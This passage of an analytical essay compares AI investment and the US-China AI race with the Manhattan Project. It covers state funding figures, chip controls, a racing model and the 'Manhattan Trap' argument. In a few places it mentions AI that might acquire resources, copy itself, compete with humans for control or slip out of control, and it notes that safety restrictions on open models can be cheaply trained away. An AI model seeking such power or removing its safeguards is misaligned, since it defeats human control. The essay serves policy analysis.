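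Genesis is only part of the federal government's spending on AI. The armed forces buy AI systems, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories, many of which will make products unrelated to AI. Spread over five years, those grants would add about $8 billion a year, and the total would still be a small fraction of the companies' spending. Counting tax breaks for data centres and equipment would raise the public contribution, though these let companies keep more of their own money, and only if they invest first.

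The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, whereas companies own nearly everything in American AI and the government is a customer, a partner and occasionally a source of grants.

### China: large totals, small public stakes

American officials usually have China in mind as their rival, and they often assume that its government is paying for its AI. The state is certainly involved, and *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a technology sector that thrives on state-backed investment. But the sums are easy to overstate because Chinese officials often announce totals that include private money.

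*Examining China's AI Financing*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, projects that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and reach $193 billion in 2027. That is only 15% to 20% of the American level, but the 2026 figure is close to the $130 billion that a Manhattan Project would cost the United States at its peak. China's economy produced about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so its AI spending is around two-thirds of 1% of GDP, and China too has passed the Manhattan Project's peak as a share of GDP.

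The gap with the United States may be closing. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies outspent Chinese ones on data centres by about ten to one in 2025. Tencent, one of the largest Chinese technology companies, nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter of 2026, to 53 billion yuan. The two Rhodium estimates may not cover quite the same spending, so it is uncertain whether the gap is narrowing.

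*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and counts over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. By this count, China has more than 40% of the American capacity. Capacity and spending give different comparisons, and some of that difference must come from the equipment. The count covers data centres of all kinds, including many that companies built before the AI boom, and a gigawatt of advanced AI chips costs far more than a gigawatt of ordinary servers. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15.

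How much of this is public? The clearest official figure is for the national AI fund, which has 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. In October 2026 an official of the industry ministry said it had begun to invest. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists the three direct investments that the fund has disclosed, all of them in leading developers of AI models:

- It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek, in a funding round that valued the company at 350 billion yuan.
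- It joined a round that valued Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, at $35 billion. The size of its stake is not public.
- It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the Chinese business of Kling AI, which generates video.

The two known sums total 2.4 billion yuan, or 4% of the fund. The DeepSeek investment would buy less than 0.3% of the company at that valuation. These stakes may bring political influence and can reassure other investors, but they pay for very little of the companies' work. Unlike a grant, they could also earn the state a profit.

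The government has put more into chips. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) in capital from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. This is also equity, and it supports the whole chip industry, not only AI chips.

Reported figures for data centres are much larger. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan to build a national network of them, with at least 80% domestic chips. Its sources said government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money, and that discussions were at an early stage.

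Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, was unimpressed, noting that officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as a projection of total investment in data infrastructure. That total includes money from companies and banks. Even if the state paid for everything, the plan would be about $60 billion a year, less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP.

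A newer projection is twice as large. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that China's economic planning agency has cited about 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. That averages 800 billion yuan a year, less than the 932 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2026 alone. The projection therefore looks mostly like a forecast of what companies will spend anyway, rather than a state budget.

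Public and private spending are harder to separate in China than in the United States. Rhodium's 13 companies include telecoms operators, and China's three big operators are state-owned. Local governments also invest through guidance funds, which use public money to attract private investors, and some subsidise companies' use of compute. Companies linked to local governments have built computing centres too.

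Not all of these centres have succeeded. In November 2026 the Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper, criticised local governments that had bought land and chips without working out who would use them, as Radar Digital reports. Some had installed chips too weak for large AI models, so China has too much poor equipment and too little good equipment. The newspaper said 71.4% of server racks nationally were occupied, which does not support the common claim that China's data centres stand empty. Everlyn and colleagues call that claim a lazy assumption. But a rented rack can still hold an idle processor. Some of the money local governments have spent has therefore bought little useful compute, and adding up their budgets would exaggerate what China has gained.

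### Europe, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Gulf

Other governments have also announced large totals that need to be broken down in the same way. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI to raise €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission promised to add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The Commission planned to use the EU budget to absorb some of the risk for other investors, and to take the initial funding from existing EU programmes.

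Japan's plan relies more on the state. In November 2024 its government promised at least 10 trillion yen, then about $65 billion, for chips and AI by the 2030 fiscal year. Roughly 6 trillion yen would be subsidies and research contracts, and the rest would be investments and loan guarantees. A guarantee costs the government money only if the borrower fails to pay, so the government could spend less than the full 10 trillion yen.

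South Korea announced a five-year fund of 150 trillion won, about $100 billion. Half was to come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors, and the fund would lend money and buy shares. The government earmarked about 30 trillion won for AI, and the fund also covers batteries, medicines and vehicles.

Japan's and South Korea's plans are small in dollars next to American companies' spending, but their economies are also much smaller than America's. Japan's 10 trillion yen is a little over 0.2% of its GDP a year, and the AI portion of South Korea's fund is about the same share. Both countries would average half of the Manhattan Project's peak share over several years, although Japan's figure includes ordinary chip factories and South Korea's includes private money. If any democracy's AI policy approaches the Manhattan Project in relative size, it is more likely to be Japan's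 or South Korea's than the Genesis Mission.

Britain has committed much less. In its 2025 spending review, the government allocated £2 billion to its AI plan, largely as direct public spending on things like computing capacity.

The Gulf states' AI spending is the hardest to measure because it goes through state-owned investors rather than an AI budget. Abu Dhabi set up an investment company called MGX in 2024, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in 2025. MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. Some of the money counted as private in American AI therefore belongs to foreign governments, which expect a return on it.

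| Programme | Sum | Period | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | varies by agency | awards, data, facilities | committed; part depends on the 2027 budget |
| China: national AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | no end date given | equity | investing; 2.4 billion yuan disclosed |
| China: chip fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan ($50 billion) | from 2024 | equity | established |
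| EU: InvestAI | €50 billion, plus €150 billion private | no end date given | mixed, with risk-sharing | announced February 2025 |
| Japan: chips and AI | over 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) | to fiscal 2030 | subsidies, investments, guarantees | announced November 2024 |
| South Korea: growth fund | 150 trillion won ($100 billion), half private | five years | loans and equity | announced 2025 |
| UK: AI plan | £2 billion | 2025 spending review | mostly direct spending | budgeted |
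| Gulf: MGX and Humain | no official total for AI | from 2024 and 2025 | equity | investing |

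## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Apart from money, AI most resembles the Manhattan Project in its dependence on scarce materials and heavy construction. It differs most in who owns the technology, who buys it and how easily a rival can copy it. Some other differences are smaller than critics suggest, because the people who built the bomb knew less and kept fewer secrets than is often assumed.

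### A weapon and an open-ended capability

The Manhattan Project had to make a weapon that exploded, and its first test, in July 1945, showed that it had succeeded. AGI has no equivalent test. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) points out that researchers cannot agree on how to test for intelligence even in animals. The paper accepts that narrower systems often have a clear test, such as beating the best human at a task. But a government that funds narrow systems is running many separate projects and has to justify each one.

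The Federation of American Scientists also argues that successful "moonshots", programmes with a single ambitious goal, had a clear goal and a clear route to it. A national AI project would have to define its goal before it could plan a route.

AI companies sell models at every stage of development, whereas a half-finished bomb is worthless. This gives taxpayers some protection against the total loss that wartime officials feared, but it also leaves an AI programme without a natural end point. Its managers can always ask for money to build a better model, and nobody can prove that the job is finished.

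The Manhattan Project's purpose changed even though its product was clearly defined. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes how the bomb began as a deterrent against a German one and became a weapon to use on Japan. Hardly anyone debated the change because so few people knew about the project. With a precise definition of AGI, a government could recognise when its programme had succeeded, but it would still have to decide what to do with the result.

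### How much did the physicists know?

Martin and Halina argue that the hard scientific work was done before the Manhattan Project started. The project drew on about half a century of atomic physics and needed very little new nuclear physics. Nobody understands intelligence that well, so they consider a crash programme for AI a much riskier investment.

The work of the 1940s was harder than this suggests. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, breaks it into steps and grades the difficulty of each. For two years the Americans did not consider a bomb that used fast neutrons, until British scientists told them that slow neutrons would produce only a fizzle. A team in the United States first isolated plutonium early in 1941. Many scientists doubted that anyone could separate the rare form of uranium on the scale required. The Project also gave up on centrifuges, which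 small teams later made about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

Martin and Halina's account of AI is also out of date. Since 2019 developers have made models much more capable without any theory of intelligence, largely by training on more data with more compute and by trying many changes to see which ones help. AI has also come to look more like the Manhattan Project in how money is spent, since most of it now goes on data centres, just as most of the project's went on production plants.

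The remaining difference is that British physicists could calculate beforehand that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their results helped persuade Washington to expand its own programme. No AI developer can calculate how much compute AGI requires, or whether today's methods will reach it, so a government cannot know how large a data centre would be enough.

### One customer and a mass market

The Army was the bomb's only customer. It did not need the bomb to be cheap and did not have to outbid anyone for the plutonium. AI companies sell to almost anybody. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in 2022 (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). AI companies' customers help pay for research and influence what the companies work on.

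One reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national AI project is that AI may turn out to be like electricity, an input that thousands of producers combine with their own equipment and data. Tanks and missiles depend on electricity too, but no government needed a Manhattan Project to generate it. Private companies make most of what armed forces use, and the state guards only the last few steps, where contractors turn ordinary inputs into weapons. On this view, a government can buy general models on the open market and keep its military applications secret.

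This reply is stronger the more work it takes to turn a general model into a military tool. In 2024, models needed a lot of extra software to complete long tasks. They now do far more without it, so a general model is closer to a finished weapon than steel is to a bomber. The electricity comparison still seems reasonable for military uses that depend on classified data or on connections to weapons and sensors, which armed forces already know how to protect. It is weaker where a general model could do the damage alone, for instance by finding flaws in an enemy's computer systems.

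The mass market also makes it hard for a state to take over only the dangerous part of AI. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a clear threshold to monitor. AI has no such threshold, since a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A government that wanted to control every model with serious military uses would also have to control the most valuable commercial products.

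### Leaked secrets and copied models

Wellerstein describes secrecy as the policy that affected everything in the Manhattan Project. Calling publicly for a new one is slightly absurd, because the original project's security officers would have silenced anyone who did so.

The secrecy started late, however, and was incomplete. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had kept the idea quiet. Once the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, three other physicists independently saw the same possibility within about a week, according to Ord. Szilard begged them not to publish, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris went ahead, and by the end of April Germany had a secret nuclear project. The Manhattan Project later hid its work from most of Congress, but Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

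The spies stole knowledge, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors and plants, which took years. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file has the finished product and can run it on rented computers.

The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to them, but other developers publish theirs. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and that users could cheaply remove the safety restrictions with a little more training. In *The Commanding Heights*, an essay on where investors will find lasting profits, Manidis and Roberts (2026) claim that new frontier models become commodities within months. This is probably too sweeping, since buyers still pay more for the best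 model. But if it is even roughly right, a state that paid for AGI might have a lead of months, whereas the American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years.

Public release also changes who makes the dangerous decisions. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear policy, compares the heads of frontier AI firms with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds this one useful as a warning about leaving enormous responsibility to single individuals. The comparison is misleading about how the harm would happen, because a president who launches a missile chooses the target, while a company that releases a model leaves millions of strangers to decide what to do with it.

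Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to address the threats from advanced AI, but a crash programme would give it less of both. Nationalisation would not necessarily solve the problem of concentrated power either, since in her own example the state holds the power.

### Owner or tenant?

In the 1940s the government owned the bomb, the plants and the patents. In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang Zhipeng, a commentator in the South China Morning Post, thinks it has since gone from owning the technology to renting it. He points to the Genesis Mission order, under which the energy secretary must secure access to proprietary datasets and identify resources that industry could supply. In his view, Washington is queuing like any other customer for services it does not control or even understand.

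Zhang is right that companies own frontier models and develop them as they choose, but he overstates the contrast. The wartime government also depended on its contractors' expertise, as DuPont's control of the work at Hanford showed. Today's government still owns the national laboratories and supercomputers that Genesis relies on.

The economic historian Adam Tooze sees the difference as one of political economy. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic edition of an essay he wrote for the Financial Times, Tooze (2026) describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy run by experts. AI, in his account, came out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. The technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. Tooze somewhat understates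 the state's part, since universities and military research agencies paid for much of the early work on AI, but he describes the current boom accurately.

He acknowledges that profit also played a part in the nuclear age. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Private contractors received much of that money and tried to keep Washington alarmed so that it would continue. In AI, however, business executives are the main actors, and when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for regulation, people immediately suspected them of protecting their market position.

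Private finance also makes AI harder to stop. In *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter post about the essay, Tooze (2026) passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Halting the AI boom might well crash it. A government could therefore want the boom to continue for financial reasons unrelated to national security, and could easily confuse those reasons with security ones.

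Governments would also find it harder to recruit the researchers today. Martin and Halina describe an unusual concentration of talent in wartime America, where physicists who had left Central Europe joined a strong younger generation of Americans. The war allowed the government to recruit nearly all of them for one purpose. AI researchers work for competing companies. A peacetime government has less authority over them and less reason to expect them to comply, so buying every data centre in the country would not give it the people who know how to use them.

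### Uranium and chips

The comparison is strongest on physical supplies. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialised chips. Few countries can produce either. Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the nuclear analogy, accept this part of it.

The United States and Britain tried to use uranium's scarcity to preserve their lead. In 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up ore and mining rights around the world. Groves had already sent geologists abroad and gathered information on more than 50 countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

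In December 1945, Groves reported to Patterson that the Trust countries controlled 97% of the world's current uranium output (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). He warned that complete control was impossible. If cost were ignored, he wrote, the Trust countries would have only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that might come into use after ten years or more, and Russia and Argentina would have the rest. He thought Soviet ore was so poor that the Soviet Union could use it soon only by disregarding cost completely.

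The Soviet government was willing to pay to get uranium. It sent geologists across the country, invested heavily in new mines and took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 it had enough ore, and in 1949 it tested a bomb. American experts had considered 1953 the earliest probable date, according to Houghton, a historian of nuclear intelligence. The shortage of ore held the Soviet programme back for a time. Ord cites an estimate by the programme's scientific director that captured German uranium brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

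Chips may be easier to control than uranium in that very few companies can make the most advanced ones, while many countries have uranium in the ground. But control is harder in other ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and that hardware controls become much less effective once somebody releases a trained model's weights.

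The uranium episode suggests that export controls on chips could delay a determined rival for some years but not stop it. China's reported plan for a national network of data centres already calls for mostly domestic chips. Even where controls work, they are not an argument for a national AI project, because a government can restrict chip exports whether or not it owns the AI companies.

### The case for state leadership anyway

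Supporters of a national AI project can accept most of these differences. They can say that the important questions are how much power AI would give a country and whether anyone could steal it, and that they never expected AI to resemble a bomb in its physics or its market.

On power, the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether superintelligence would be a "wonder weapon" that might break through cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and speed up all other research. No government would be comfortable leaving such a weapon to a private company's board. But this argument depends on a capability that may not arrive, and has little bearing on the more ordinary AI that a state programme would produce first.

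The argument from security is better because it builds on one of the critics' own points. If a thief can copy a finished model, which nobody could have done with Hanford, then guarding the model matters more than guarding the bomb's designs did. Aschenbrenner doubted that start-ups could keep out foreign intelligence services. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven safety features for such a project. She notes that development is currently done mainly by private companies with minimal oversight. People who want a state project see private ownership as the problem to be solved, so pointing out that the Manhattan Project differed in this respect does not answer their argument.

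The history only partly supports them. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its isolated sites and military guards. Hatz reports that Ord concludes from this that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Ideas are especially hard to guard because researchers carry them in their heads. A state could probably protect weights, which are files on particular machines, much better than the methods behind them.

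Strategic importance can justify a leading role for the state without justifying state ownership. Private companies build bombers and submarines under strict security rules, and governments keep many of the designs secret. Anyone who argues that AI needs something closer to the Manhattan Project would have to show that rules of this kind would fail for AI companies. They might fail, given how quickly the companies move and how many people use their products, but the analogy with the bomb is not evidence that they would.

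### What an analogy can prove

Americans have called for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Wellerstein found that such phrases were rare in books during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union fell. Martin and Halina explain that people invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo to borrow the authority of a famous success and suggest that their own project will succeed too.

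The Manhattan Project is a biased choice of precedent because it is known to have succeeded. Martin and Halina also mention the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after its expected cost had reached $12 billion, but nobody proposes it as a model for AI. A fair test of large state projects would have to include the failures, because one success cannot show how often such projects work.

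The bomb offers slightly more evidence than a single case because, as Ord points out, all five major powers in the war tried to build one. Only the United States, which committed far more than the others, had a bomb by 1945. This supports the claim that a half-hearted programme would have failed. But the five programmes were not independent, since Britain shared its results with the United States, and they were all trying to build the same thing. They cannot show how much commitment AGI would require.

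The Manhattan Project proved that a government can go from laboratory research to a new weapon in about three years, given a clear technical goal, a great deal of money and a war. Its success does not mean that the same methods would work without those conditions, or that they were the best available at the time.

Hatz defends more modest uses of nuclear history, which do not require AI to be much like a bomb. Deterrence theory gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry. Old proposals for international control of atomic energy make bold ideas about AI easier to discuss. Failures, such as the attempt to monopolise uranium, can be useful too.

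Martin and Halina themselves think one part of the comparison holds. The Manhattan Project built the bomb but failed to manage it. In the Franck Report of June 1945, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race. The government used the bomb two months later. The scientists and engineers who build advanced AI for a state should not expect to decide how it is used.

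For most other purposes, Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and governments later had to regulate. That comparison fits AI's ownership and many uses much better, but it fits less well where a rival could get the whole product by stealing a single file, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

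## Is there a race like the one that drove the Manhattan Project?

The Americans who started the Manhattan Project thought they were racing Germany, but by the autumn of 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war. The United States and China do compete over AI today, and their best models are months apart. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, and an American crash programme might give it a reason to start.

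### The race against Germany

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in the country. Germany also controlled the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need.

Early in 1942, however, the German army's weapons office decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed most of the research to civilian institutes. That June, Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer recalled in his memoirs that they asked for surprisingly little money, and that he abandoned the bomb project in the autumn after they told him to expect nothing for three or four years. A small reactor programme continued. By common estimates it cost Germany about $2 million,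 a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's cost. German physicists never achieved the self-sustaining chain reaction that a team in Chicago produced in December 1942.

The Americans knew none of this when Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants that same month. The Allies took the threat seriously enough to attack the Norwegian plant in 1943, first with commandos and then with bombers. Groves created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a senior German physicist had left behind and concluded that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Groves wanted firmer proof, which Alsos found in April 1945 when it reached the last German experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch.

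Work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of 1944, but hardly any of his colleagues did. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials expected Congress to investigate if they spent $2 billion without producing a bomb. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he published this account four decades later.

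The Soviet Union had begun a small programme in 1943, helped by spies' reports. The physicist Georgy Flyorov had already warned Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested secret work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. It tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. President Truman then ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by 1955 both countries had one. The Americans had built their first bomb because they feared a race with Germany, and their success helped start one with the Soviet Union.

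In the first race, the Americans overestimated Germany, while German physicists underestimated the United States so badly that Heisenberg, held in England in August 1945, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. This history shows that a government with little information may plan for the worst case, and that a programme of this size may continue after that case turns out to be false. It doesn't show that governments should always discount a rival.

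### How far apart are the best models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that China's leading model was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and reports that every model at the frontier in that period was American. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying begin to hurt.

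Other figures suggest that the US and China are nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the performance gap between them at 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3% and calls it the lowest on record.

These figures can all be right. What a 3% difference means depends on how the test is scaled. If the best models gain only a few percentage points in half a year, 3% is several months' work. Months are the better measure for a race because they indicate how long the leader could stop before the rival caught up.

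The gap may also have narrowed this year. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, have trailed closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't compare China with the United States directly, but Chinese companies have concentrated on open models, as the German broadcaster DW notes. All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, so the true gap is larger if American companies are holding back stronger ones.

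The AI race also has more than two competitors. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

### What is each government racing for?

Trump has been clear that there is a race. In July 2025, at an event named after winning the AI race, he declared that America was "going to win it". In September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves open what winning would mean. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* sees no clear prize or finish line and calls the race a "convenient fiction". That is too strong, because getting a certain military capability several months before China could matter a great deal even without a finish line.

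Chinese official plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. There are exceptions, such as in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention both to developing "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

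Official Chinese texts also describe dangers that American advocates of a race tend to play down. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which refers to potentially catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government gives up little by making such statements. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries expressing concern while China closes the gap.

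Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is secretly racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race is almost entirely a construction of US-associated actors. They add that the US has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China.

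This evidence is decent but limited. Germany saw no sign of a Manhattan Project in 1943 either, and Chinese companies do talk about AGI and superintelligence even if their government rarely does. But a secret national project would probably leave traces. It would need enormous data centres, and its researchers would stop publishing. Flyorov guessed what the Americans were doing from that kind of silence. China's leading developers still publish their models for anyone to download.

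### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Most papers on AI races cite a simple mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

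A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The teams reach an equilibrium, where none gains by changing its choice alone, when the benefit and the cost of cutting safety are equal:

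s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
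|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model, although more teams can lower it when capability matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so doubling the lead doubles the precautions, up to the maximum.

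Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams cannot make agreements and that precautions always slow teams down.

The model has no budget, but state money could change each of its terms. Money that puts one team far ahead lets it be more careful, while money that helps a follower catch up has the opposite effect. A government that funds several rival teams raises n. Paying for safety research that makes precautions less burdensome is equivalent to raising μ, which always lowers the risk. A government that treats AI as a contest for national survival probably raises e, because it sees more at stake in losing than a company, which would lose only sales. An unlimited budget could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it paid for.

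State secrecy would reduce what teams know, which is an advantage in the model. But the model's uninformed teams still know the odds and assume that their rivals are average. In 1942, the Americans assumed that Germany might be ahead. If secrecy makes each side imagine the worst, the advantage may disappear.

### Would a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify racing are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both beliefs are true, the paper argues, racing has three dangers.

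One danger is war. China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished its project, since afterwards China would be defenceless. Secrecy does not solve this problem, because if Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Another danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires very sudden progress, and the faster the progress, the less time there is to work out how to control the result. The last danger is that the few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one.

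They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs to each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

On these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could give a state that much confidence.

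But the conclusion depends on assumed payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about survival would then race, and would hold back only if an agreement cut the 20% to below 10%. The choice therefore depends on how dangerous officials think the technology is, and many of them don't seem to think it is very dangerous.

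The argument about inspections is also weaker now that companies build the very largest data centres to serve paying customers. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need data centres of that size. Inspectors can now learn little about such a data centre's purpose from a satellite photograph. They would have to find out what the chips inside were doing, which is much more intrusive.

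The danger of war is also less certain than *The Manhattan Trap* implies. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless research, particularly while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme before 1949, although it alone had the bomb. Rendall and colleagues worry more about a crisis in which one side can see that the other's AI is improving itself very quickly, or about an AI race worsening a confrontation over Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made.

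Still, Katzke and Futerman have a good answer to anyone who rejects their assumptions. If superintelligence would bring only a gradual advantage, racing is less dangerous, but there is also less need for a Manhattan Project to build it first.

### Is racing worthwhile if the other side may not be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question that decisive advantage. A country might dominate a rival whose AI was far behind, but the rival could be only one or two steps behind, and it could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. A lead of seven or eight months might not be enough. A lead that long would matter more if AI greatly accelerated AI research, since the leader would gain more each month, but they think losing control is also most likely then.

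They also argue that a race would make much safety research useless, because testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if somebody can stop when the test finds them, and those in a race cannot. Even perfect technical control of AI would leave other dangers, such as deliberate misuse or a war started by the losing side, and governments need time to negotiate and legislate against those.

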